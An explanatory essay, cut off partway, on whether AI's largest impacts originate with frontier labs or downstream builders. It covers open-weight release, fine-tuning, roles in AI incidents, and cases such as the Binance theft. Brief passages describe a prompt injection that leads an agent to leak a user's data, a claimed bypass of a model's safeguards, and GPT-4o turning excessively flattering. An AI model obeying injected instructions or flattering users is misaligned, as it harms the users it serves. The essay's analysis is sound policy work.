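# Will the largest impacts of AI come from frontier labs or from downstream builders?

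## Who makes, modifies and uses AI models

A few companies, called frontier developers or frontier labs, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. Thousands of other companies, public bodies and individuals build on those models by putting them inside products, connecting them to other software, or training them further for one line of work. A downstream builder is anyone who makes a product, a system or a modified model out of a model that someone else trained.

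Whether the largest effects of AI come from frontier labs or downstream builders matters for the design of law. The largest effects here are transformative ones, meaning effects on the economy, security or political order comparable to those of the largest past technologies, or a catastrophe on that scale. If such effects start inside a few labs, a government can address them by regulating those labs, which are few enough to name and inspect. If they start with builders, rules for the labs may not cover the person who takes the decisive step. Many cases will fall in between, since a builder often depends on a capability that a lab put into the model.

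Developers distribute models in two main ways. A closed model runs only on the developer's own service or a partner's, so the developer can watch how customers use it and can withdraw it. An open-weight model has trained parameters (the numbers that determine its output) that anyone can download, run and modify. In late 2026 the leading closed models are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, and cites a British government estimate that such models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, GPT-OSS.

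### From chips to weights

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and by late August the American legal software company Harvey had turned it into a model for lawyers.

SUERF, a European forum for research on money and finance, divides the AI supply chain into five layers: specialised chips, cloud computing, training data, general-purpose models, and applications. Moonshot got its chips through a cloud provider. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web, Alibaba supplied the 20,000 Nvidia chips in Moonshot's K3 cluster. Alibaba also invests in Moonshot and competes with it through the Qwen models. Alibaba disputes what Bloomberg's sources said about the type of chip, but not the deal itself.

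The chip maker, the cloud provider, and any government with power over either can refuse at this step, but refusals do not always hold. The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese firms, and China blocks their import. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* cites the US government's claim that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems anyway and rented time on foreign clouds.

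Once the chips are in place, the developer trains the model. A model of this kind is a neural network, a program made of many simple linked units. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that set the strength of the links, and K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and images through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for general-purpose models. Training compute is the total number of calculations used in training, and some laws use it to decide when their duties apply. In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model on chosen examples and rewards good answers until it does what the developer wants.

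A cheaper way to develop a capable model is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Distillation can spread skills, including those of closed models, whose weights are not public. It cannot by itself advance the state of the art, because it needs a teacher that already has the skill.

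The teacher model's owner may or may not agree to distillation. Wu (2026), in *中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, writes that Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, used open-weight models including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 to generate training data for its first open-weight model, Inkling. Anthropic, by contrast, forbids customers to train rival systems with Claude. A customer of a closed model could still use distillation to get weights of its own, but doing so would break such a rule.

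### Release

Until a developer releases a model's weights, nobody outside the company can use the model without the company's help. Moonshot's K3 was in practice a closed model for its first ten days or so. Moonshot unveiled it in mid-July and offered it only through its own service. Three days later, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had outrun its computing capacity, Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

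The company published K3's weights on 27 July. At the time, K3 ranked third in overall intelligence on Artificial Analysis's tests, behind the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The newsletter Interconnected put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. But running the 2.8-trillion-parameter model requires a rack of expensive servers, which most small firms would have to rent.

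The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page allows anyone to use, copy, modify and sell the model free of charge, with two commercial conditions:

- A company that sells access to the model itself, which the licence terms "Model as a Service", needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

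The first condition exempts end-user products that embed the model in specific features, and both conditions exempt internal use and use through Moonshot's certified partners. So nearly everyone can use K3 freely, but large cloud companies still need Moonshot's consent to resell it.

Moonshot's licence is a legal limit, and the company has no technical means of enforcing it on copies on other people's machines. This is the main change that release brings. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, describes open-weight release as irreversible, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later. A company that releases weights gives up the ability to gate access, monitor use and roll back the release. The host of a closed model can also fix a flaw for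 every customer at once, while a fix to open weights works only where downstream developers install it.

A model's weights are only part of what its developers can publish. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a family of six models, released with their weights, 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 intermediate checkpoints and the code for each step of the process. Outsiders can use this material to study how the developers made the models, but most builders need only the weights.

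### Fine-tuning, scaffold and product

For years, Harvey had sent its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August 2026 it announced Tenet, its own legal model, which it made by fine-tuning K3. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does.

Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes the training method. The company assembled about 1,750 practice assignments, each with a short request worded as a law firm partner might word it, a folder of client documents, and a marking scheme that averaged 50 pass-or-fail points. K3 attempted each assignment several times, a second language model marked the attempts, and training then shifted K3 towards whatever had scored well. Harvey used a technique known as LoRA, which trains a much smaller set of corrections to apply on top of K3's weights instead of changing all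 of them. The work took two months and about 150 Nvidia chips, less than a hundredth of the number on which Moonshot reportedly trained K3, though the chip types may differ. Tenet completed almost twice as many of Harvey's reserved test tasks as the unmodified K3 did.

Harvey had announced Tenet by 27 August, only one month after K3's public download opened on 27 July, so either part of the two months of work was on another model or Harvey and its partners had K3 early. A competitor without early access could still have started on 27 July without contacting Moonshot.

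Harvey trained Tenet with Fireworks, a firm that provides computing and software for open models. Fireworks was the company that could have refused Harvey at this step, because it supplied the machines. If it had refused, Harvey would have needed another chip supplier, but it could have used the same weights there.

A model alone only turns inputs into outputs. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act over many steps. In Harvey's training set-up, the scaffold let the model search a client's files, read documents and draft work, and a single attempt could take more than 1,000 turns. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* treats an AI system as a mix of weights, tools and harness, and so argues that open weights alone are not a product. Closed developers can design all the layers together, from the chips to the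 user interface, which the essay considers a clear advantage.

Closed developers can also decide whose scaffold their customers use. Anthropic stopped covering outside agent tools under ordinary Claude subscriptions from 5 April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*. To keep using these tools with Claude, customers had to buy extra usage or pay through the API, the interface other software uses to call a model. The company's reason was commercial, since agents that run all day use far more computing than a flat monthly fee covers.

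The last steps in the chain are the product and its user. Harvey sells its software to law firms, and a firm that uses it on its cases is the deployer. Harvey can close the firm's account, and the firm can cancel the account or forbid its lawyers to use the software. Moonshot can do nothing at this stage and may not know which firms are involved.

### Builders who rent and builders who hold

Some downstream builders pay to send requests to a closed model on its developer's servers, and the developer can cut off their access. Others have their own copy of a model's weights, which the developer cannot take back.

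Every customer renting Anthropic's best models lost access to them in June 2026. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under export controls on 12 June. The order, a single letter to Anthropic, covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. An official told Axios that the government acted because another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off Americans too. The government later lifted the controls, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reported that the company planned to start restoring access on 1 July. For nearly three weeks, builders whose products relied on Fable 5 had to switch to another model or stop offering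 them.

Anthropic also cuts off customers on its own initiative. Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* reported that it had stopped Elon Musk's company xAI from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic had earlier withdrawn OpenAI's access, and it limited the coding service Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. A builder in this position can look for another supplier. When Anthropic tightened its rules on outside tools, the creator of one such tool, OpenCode, told users in a post covered by VentureBeat that he would work with OpenAI instead, which still left him dependent on a frontier lab.

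BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, built a model for its factories by adding its manufacturing expertise and production-line data to Chinese open-weight models. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes applications of it in BOE plants across the country. BOE could keep using its copy even if the developers of the underlying models closed or their government ordered them to stop distribution.

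BOE and Cursor are both downstream, because they build on models that someone else trained. Only BOE's use is permissionless, meaning that it does not need the consent of the company whose technology it builds on, and that company cannot revoke it. Discussions of AI policy can easily confuse a builder's place in the supply chain with who has the power to stop it, which makes a rule for closed models look as if it reaches all builders. Such a rule reaches builders who rent access to a model, because the developer can monitor them and refuse service, but the developer has no such power over permissionless builders.

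A company can also rent one model and train another. Cursor rents Claude for its users and also offers them its own coding model, Composer 2. According to Wu, Cursor trained Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. Harvey holds the weights of Tenet, but law firms that use the model rent it from Harvey. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster 2025) treats openness as a type of relation between firms. On that view, the useful question about any builder is whom it depends on and for what.

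Builders who hold weights still depend on others. They need chips or a cloud provider, and Tse and colleagues expect that cost and expertise will mostly limit malicious modification of the largest models to well-resourced actors. Smaller models run on a personal device, so that limit does not apply to them. Builders also have no right to a developer's next model. Moonshot followed K3 with the weights of the larger Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, but the K3 licence does not oblige it to publish anything further. If it stopped, everyone who had K3 would keep it, but to get anything better they would have to rent a model or find another open developer.

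## What it means for an impact to originate with someone

When a lawyer drafts a court filing with Harvey's Tenet, four parties have had a hand in the result. Moonshot trained K3, Harvey fine-tuned it and built a product around it, a law firm bought the product, and the lawyer typed the request. If the filing contains a serious mistake, any of the four could be the answer to the question of where the mistake came from. They hold four different roles:

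- The creator of the capability trained the model that can do the task.
- The assembler modified the model, or connected it to data, tools and a scaffold, to make a working system.
- The deployer decided to put the system to use in a particular setting.
- The user gave the system the request or input that led to the effect.

One company can hold several roles. In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot produced a message telling a student to die. Google had trained the model, built the chatbot and offered it to the public, so it was creator, assembler and deployer, and the student was the user. The line between creator and assembler can also be unclear. Harvey's fine-tuning made Tenet much better than K3 at Harvey's legal test tasks, so Harvey created some of the capability and also assembled the system.

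Records of AI incidents often use fewer roles. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) follows the European Union's AI Act in separating providers of a system from deployers, and does not count a person who uses an AI system privately as a deployer. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, uses "deployer" more broadly. It lists hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems as deployers alongside Meta. One data set may therefore record an event as the failure of a company's system, while another also records it as the work of outsiders.

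Deployers seem harder to identify than providers. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models code the same sample of incidents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Over three runs, kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers.

A list of who held each role does not show how much each contributed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an accident with an AI agent as the end of a chain of causes, as aviation investigators do with a crash. Some causes lie in the system, such as the training data, the scaffold or a developer's standing instructions to the model. Others lie in the context, such as the tools and web pages the agent uses. Both kinds of cause lead to errors in how the agent reads a situation or chooses an action.

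In one of their examples, an agent opens a web page that contains malicious instructions and then sends a user's private information to a stranger. Whoever built the agent could have prevented this by filtering the text that reached the model, and whoever ran it could have done so by blocking sites known to carry such text.

Even a company with full access to its own system can struggle to find the cause of a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem.

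### The counterfactual test and the prevention test

The counterfactual test is whether an impact would have happened soon anyway without a given actor. Applying it means estimating when an equivalent effect would otherwise have arrived. A lab that develops a medicine makes a large difference if the medicine would have come ten years later without it, but only a month's difference if a rival would have found it the next month. If an impact is worth *v* a year and an actor brought it forward by *d* years, the actor's contribution is roughly *v* × *d*. The formula can underestimate an actor's contribution to a harm, because a delay might have given defenders time to prevent it.

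An actor passes the prevention test if it could have stopped the impact alone, by refusing, withdrawing or repairing something within its power while everyone else behaved as they actually did. Several actors can pass this test for the same event, since removing any one necessary contribution would have prevented it.

The two tests can give different results. An officer who approves an air strike could have refused, and so passes the prevention test. But if that officer had never joined the army, someone else in the same post would probably have approved the same target, so the officer fails the counterfactual test.

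The reverse can happen with open weights. Suppose a developer releases a model far ahead of its rivals, and two years later a stranger uses it in an attack that no other model could have supported. The attack would not have happened so soon without the developer, but the developer could not have stopped it on the day. Its only chance to prevent the attack was to withhold the model from everyone two years earlier, when it could not have known about the attack.

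The outcome of the counterfactual test also depends on whether the actor is one company or a group. In November 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. If either company had not existed, mathematicians would still have had a proof at about the same time. If neither had existed, they would probably have waited much longer. Frontier labs therefore pass the test as a group, though neither company passes it alone. The group outcome matters more for comparing labs with downstream builders, but the single-company outcome applies to a government that can reach only some of the labs.

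A rule on a single actor prevents an impact only if that actor can stop its own part in it and nobody else is ready to supply what the actor withholds.

### Three events with divided origins

Three events from 2026 are hard to attribute to anyone. In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. In October thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after hijacking one of its AI tools. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, in that campaign.

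| Role | Aaronson-Ambainis proof | Binance theft | Minab strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator of the capability | Anthropic | Unknown | Anthropic, according to press reports |
| Assembler | PSI | Binance, as far as is known | Palantir |
| Deployer | PSI | Binance | The US military |
| User | PSI's researchers | Binance's staff, then the thieves | Military personnel |

### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

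Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture in the late 2000s. It concerns yes-or-no questions about a long string of random bits. If a quantum computer looks at the string *T* times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2*T*. The conjecture is that any such polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, has at least one influential bit, meaning that flipping the bit noticeably changes the polynomial's value on average. If this is true, an ordinary computer could read that bit, find the next influential one, and continue until the polynomial is nearly constant. It could then estimate the quantum computer's answer for most strings. A quantum computer therefore could not answer questions of this kind with exponentially fewer looks.

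*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how PSI's research system, running on the company's own infrastructure, used instances of a non-public Anthropic model to prove the conjecture. The system completed the proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The proof builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and other mathematicians. A Stanford group had settled a special case in August.

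The proof came from PSI, a downstream builder, but Anthropic passes the prevention test because it could have blocked the work by refusing to let PSI use its non-public model.

The counterfactual test is harder to apply. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks that humans would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. The wait would probably have been shorter, because several labs' models are now settling open problems. But Aaronson was also surprised that the conjecture was not among the results OpenAI published in October, and supposed that the company must have tried it. If so, a leading lab had failed only weeks earlier, and either Anthropic's model or PSI's system supplied something that OpenAI lacked.

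Aaronson does not know how much PSI's harness contributed compared with the model. Two more runs with the same computing budget could help separate their contributions: Anthropic's model in a plain harness, and PSI's harness around a weaker model. If the plain harness also led to the proof, PSI's main contribution would be the choice of problem. That would still matter, since a model can be capable of proving a theorem for months before anyone asks it to. If both runs failed, the proof would have needed the strong model and the special harness together, and neither company could claim most of the credit.

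### The Binance theft

The thieves prepared for five months, according to Binance's incident report of 3 November, as retold in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his work and his colleagues. In September they contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and interviewed him for a post at a fake company. He then downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

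On 20 October the attackers used the AI tool, together with the second engineer's computer, to reach the devices of two wallet engineers. On one device they found a token, a kind of digital key, that let its holder install software on Binance's systems, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. They took 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, then took bitcoin and other currencies.

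Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. Binance's fuller report four days later also mentioned the AI tool. Anyone relying on the early statement would have had no reason to classify the theft as an AI incident.

Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI makes hacking much easier, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents his remark as blaming AI for the breach. Segal's view fits the published sequence of events better, because fake recruiters and tampered downloads are old methods and the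 AI that the report describes belonged to the victim. Zhao may be right about hacking in general, but his remark is weak evidence about this case.

Binance passes the prevention test in three ways. It could have given the tool less access, kept powerful tokens off engineers' laptops, or caught the malware in the coding test. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access among the contextual causes of agent incidents because attackers can exploit it. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and the wallet system.

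The developer of the underlying model was in a much weaker position, whoever it was. The thieves worked from a real employee's computer, so their requests may have looked like ordinary work. If the tool used an open-weight model running on Binance's own machines, the developer would not have seen the requests at all.

The counterfactual test is inconclusive for the AI tool. The attackers already had a foothold inside the company and had spent months on the operation, so they might have reached the wallet engineers by another route. Binance would probably have faced some attempt anyway. The company reported stopping 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026, and the FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, though North Korea denies this.

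### The school in Minab

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on the school on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

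The language model's role is even less clear. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported that month. The public therefore does not know whether Claude helped select the school, summarised information about it, or was not involved.

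Each suggested cause leads to a different originator. If the main cause was outdated intelligence, analysts without AI could have made the same mistake from the same records, and the failure lies with the people who kept those records. If the main cause was over-reliance on AI, responsibility moves towards the commanders who chose the pace of the work, and perhaps towards Palantir. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every minute and a half, which leaves people little time to notice an old entry. If officers ignored warnings, someone had the information needed to stop the strike.

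The military passes the prevention test, since its personnel could have refused the target. Anthropic almost certainly fails it for this strike. Its head did not know months later whether Claude was involved, so the company was in no position to intervene on the day. Anthropic could have acted earlier by refusing to supply Claude for military use, but Palantir might then have put another company's model into Maven.

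Investigators could settle much of this with the records that Ezell and colleagues recommend for any agent incident: logs of the system's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. The military and its contractors presumably hold those records for Maven.

### Five classes of impact

The three events also differ in kind. One is a scientific discovery, one a theft and one a wartime disaster, and evidence about one says little about who originates the others. A useful sorting has five classes:

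- Productive uses and discoveries include economic gains, new medicines and proofs such as PSI's.
- Frequent harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, usually hurt a few people at a time but happen so often that the total is large.
- Rare misuse on a large scale covers the deliberate use of AI to kill many people or to attack major computer systems.
- Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it.
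- Concentration of power means that a small group uses AI to gain lasting dominance over an economy, a government or armed forces.

The boundaries are not perfect. The Binance theft was large enough for the class of rare misuse, but if the AI tool only saved the thieves some time, it was mostly an ordinary theft. The Minab strike's death toll was also large enough, but press accounts describe a military mistake rather than deliberate misuse.

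The classes also need different kinds of evidence. Frequent harms leave records that researchers can count. Large-scale misuse and loss of control are rare or have not yet happened at the scale people fear, so claims about them must rely more on tests of what models can do and on arguments about who could stop them. Concentration of power may build up over years without any single event to record.

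The importance of each role also depends on the kind of impact. Fraud involves a user who intends the harm, but when people lose control of an AI system there may be no such user, so the impact's origin depends on who created the capability, who assembled the system and who decided to run it.

### The trouble with a single percentage

Under the two tests, the shares of AI's impact that originate with frontier labs and with downstream builders need not add up to 100%. Anthropic and PSI could each have stopped PSI's proof, so on the prevention test each has a 100% share, for a total of 200%. On the counterfactual test, OpenAI and Anthropic each have almost no share in the proof of VP ≠ VNP, because the other company would have supplied it. The total is then close to zero, even though the proof exists.

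The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, makes such shares add up by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. If PSI's proof needed both Anthropic and PSI, each gets half. OpenAI and Anthropic also get half each for VP ≠ VNP, where either company was enough alone. But a government that wanted to block work like PSI's would need to bind only Anthropic or PSI, while for VP ≠ VNP it would have to bind both OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawmakers need to know about that difference, but the shares are the same in both cases.

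Percentages also depend on how broad the categories are. Allmendinger and colleagues measured how often a company involved in an AI incident had never disclosed, in its filings to American investors, the type of risk behind the incident. Across the same 1,901 incidents and the same filings, the share was 50% with 24 types of risk, 42% with seven broad types, and 26% if the disclosure of any AI harm counted.

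The weight given to each class can change the total even more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that labs originate 20% of productive uses and 90% of the danger from loss of control. Someone who gives productive uses nine times the weight of loss of control will put the labs' overall share at 27%, while someone who weighs the two equally will put it at 55%. They agree about where impacts originate and differ only in how much weight they give a possible catastrophe relative to everyday benefits.

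## What earlier computing platforms show about outside builders

A platform is a technology that people other than its maker build products on. AI models are platforms, as are the personal computer, the web, the iPhone and the large social networks. Those older platforms have existed long enough to show who built their most important uses, who made money from them and where harm arose.

Advocates of open AI often cite this history. Andy Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that the internet stayed open because particular people chose to keep it so, and that this led to innovation no single company could have planned. He wants the same for AI. Whether the history supports him depends on why outsiders did well and whether the same reasons apply to AI models.

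### Why makers miss uses of their own technology

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term general-purpose technology in 1995. Bresnahan's *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (2012) gives three conditions for it: people use the technology widely, it keeps improving, and it makes further inventions possible in the industries that apply it. Computers meet all three. *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge* adds that information technology has little value until somebody invents useful applications. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) makes a similar point about AI models, whose value in a given application often depends on substantial adaptation after a customer adopts them.

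The maker of such a technology seldom knows what other industries could do with it. Bresnahan expresses the problem as a formula. Invention A costs *r* and is worth *V*(A) alone. Invention B, perhaps from a customer's industry, would add a further value *V*(A,B) when combined with A, and A's inventor would get a share *s* of that. But the inventor may not know about B. If *k* is the probability that the inventor finds B and can make the two work together, the expected profit from A is:

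*V*(A) − *r* + *k* × *s* × *V*(A,B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A costs 10 to invent and earns 8 alone, and that combining it with B would add 20, shared equally. With *k* at 10%, A's inventor expects to lose 1, so nobody invents A. If B is already on sale, the inventor can examine it, and *k* might rise to 80%, which turns the expected loss into a profit of 6. Putting even a crude general technology on the market can therefore prompt specialists elsewhere to invent things for it. The theory does not imply that the specialists will get rich, because Bresnahan leaves open how the parties divide the gain.

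Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) had already made a related argument about knowledge in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, which covers which functions a network should perform and which it should leave to the programs at either end. Their main example is sending a file from one computer to another. The network can check for errors in transit, but a disk fault or a software mistake in either computer can also damage the file. Only the program at the receiving end can check the finished copy against the original. Since it has to do that anyway, making the network perfectly reliable adds little.

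Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trusted the network's own checks, which covered data only while it moved between machines. One faulty machine along the route swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to repair them by hand from old printouts.

Saltzer and colleagues call their principle a guideline and show that the right way to handle damaged data depends on the use. In a live phone call, the network should not resend damaged data, because the delay is worse than a brief gap in the sound. For a recorded message, accuracy matters more than delay. A network with either choice built in would serve the other use badly, so a simple network that builds in neither suits more uses, including ones its designers never thought of. Their argument is about correctness and efficiency.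 Legal scholars later used it to argue that internet providers should treat all data alike, but that conclusion also requires assumptions about competition.

### Generativity and permission

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2006), in *The Generative Internet*, defines generativity as a technology's capacity to "produce unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences". He gives four criteria:

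- Leverage is the amount of effort that the technology saves, and the range of tasks it helps with.
- Adaptability covers both the number of uses it has as it stands and how readily people can modify it for others.
- Ease of mastery depends on the skill that people need to adopt and adapt it.
- Accessibility depends on how readily people can obtain and control it, given its price, the law and any secrecy about how it works.

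Paper does well on all four of Zittrain's criteria. An aeroplane has great leverage, but it is expensive and hard to fly or modify. The criteria do not require open source code. Zittrain counts Microsoft Windows as generative even though its code is secret, because anyone can write a program for it and any owner can install that program without asking Microsoft.

The Internet Governance Project objects that generativity, as Zittrain describes it, is an outcome that depends more on politics, economics and earlier choices than on technical design. On that view, calling the personal computer generative only restates that people built many things with it. The objection works well against the concept as a whole but less well against accessibility, because an observer can check in advance whether the supplier is able to refuse outside builders.

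Adam Thierer, a policy researcher at the pro-market Mercatus Center, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) that inventors should not need approval from public officials unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He allows precaution where harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and gives restrictions on uranium as an obvious example.

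Developers can build on a platform without needing the government's permission and still need a company's, as they usually do with closed AI models. Writers have argued over whether "permissionless" should mean freedom from both requirements. Truth on the Market's *Permissionless innovation does not mean “no contracts required”* (2014) criticises those who stretch the word to include using other people's content without their consent.

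### Four platforms compared

| Question | Apple II | The web | iPhone App Store | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the platform? | Apple | Researchers and public agencies, with no single owner | Apple | Companies such as Facebook |
| Who built the uses that mattered? | Mostly independent software firms | Anyone with a server | Mostly outside developers | The owners, with content from users |
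| Whose permission did builders need? | Nobody's | The US government's, until the early 1990s | Apple's, for each app | The owner's |
| Who earned the money? | Apple and software firms | Website owners, then a few giants | Apple and developers | The owners, through advertising |
| Where did harm arise? | Malicious programs | Malicious programs and websites | Bad apps that passed review, and Apple's own rules | Users' posts and the owners' designs |

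### VisiCalc

VisiCalc, released in 1979, was the first electronic spreadsheet, a grid that recalculates its figures when the user changes one of them. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston wrote it at their company Software Arts, and Dan Fylstra's company Personal Software published it. The three discussed their choice of the Apple II at a workshop transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *PC Software* (2004).

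According to *VisiCorp History*, the publisher's first-hand account, Bricklin had planned to write the program for a small DEC computer. Fylstra persuaded him to switch and lent him an Apple II that he had bought from Steve Jobs personally. The prototype was in BASIC, a programming language that came with the machine. The program did not need Apple's approval, and Apple could not have stopped it once the computer was sold. Apple also looks weak on the counterfactual test, since Bricklin might well have produced a spreadsheet on DEC's machine.

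Many customers bought an Apple specifically to run VisiCalc, according to the Computer History Museum's *Software*, and the abstract of the museum's 2004 interview with Fylstra credits the program with selling tens of thousands of Apple IIs. Apple earned its money from the computers, while Software Arts received 35.7% of the publisher's sales. At the peak, that share came to about $1 million a month, which implies sales of roughly $2.8 million a month for the publisher.

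VisiCalc's inventors did not keep the market for long. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, a lawsuit between Software Arts and VisiCalc's publisher drained the money needed to update the program. Software Arts' revenue fell almost 75% in one year, to $3 million in 1984. In 1985 Bricklin sold what was left of the company to Lotus, whose rival spreadsheet 1-2-3 had overtaken VisiCalc, and Lotus soon discontinued VisiCalc.

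Spending on application software grew from $1.3 billion in 1980 to $63 billion in 2000, according to Zittrain's figures, but most of the money went to large firms. By 2004, more than half of American software companies had two to four employees, while the 0.2% with over 5,000 employees took about two-thirds of the revenue.

### The web and the closed services

In the 1980s, home users usually went online through a closed service such as CompuServe or, later, Prodigy and AOL. By 1983, CompuServe subscribers could read news, and they could send e-mail, post on message boards and play simple games, but only with other subscribers. CompuServe or its formal partners had written all of these functions. By 1994, Zittrain writes, the service had almost two million subscribers, but its core functions had hardly changed.

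The internet also had a gatekeeper at first. Thierer quotes a 1982 MIT handbook that told students it was illegal to use the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, for anything that did not directly support government business. The authorities did not open the internet to commerce until the early 1990s.

Home computers still could not connect easily to the internet, and no large software company hurried to fix this. The fix came from Peter Tattam, a psychology department employee at the University of Tasmania, whose program Trumpet Winsock let Windows computers go online. Tim Berners-Lee had designed the web so that anyone could add to it, and the web and programs like Tattam's drew users away from closed services such as CompuServe. Shops that had paid to appear in CompuServe's "Electronic Mall" had to compete with websites that anyone could set up. The closed services became ordinary internet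 providers.

People disagree about why the open network won. Zittrain points to its design and to a network effect, in which more users attracted more sites, which attracted more users. Thierer gives much of the credit to US policy, including Section 230, a 1996 law that protected websites from liability for what their users posted. Konwinski credits choices by individuals. The internet happened only once, so its history can't show how much each cause mattered. Computers also became cheaper in the same years, which would have helped under any policy.

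The web server, the program that sends pages to visitors, offers a slightly clearer comparison because several companies competed to supply it. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, recalled in 2026 that Netscape and Microsoft both tried to build every feature into their own servers. Apache kept its server simple and let anyone add an extension, and within a few years it was by far the most popular. Apache was also free, which probably helped.

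### The iPhone App Store

When Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, outside developers could build only web apps for it. Apple opened the App Store in July 2008 and has since reviewed each app before listing it. It takes up to 30% of the price of paid apps and of digital purchases inside apps.

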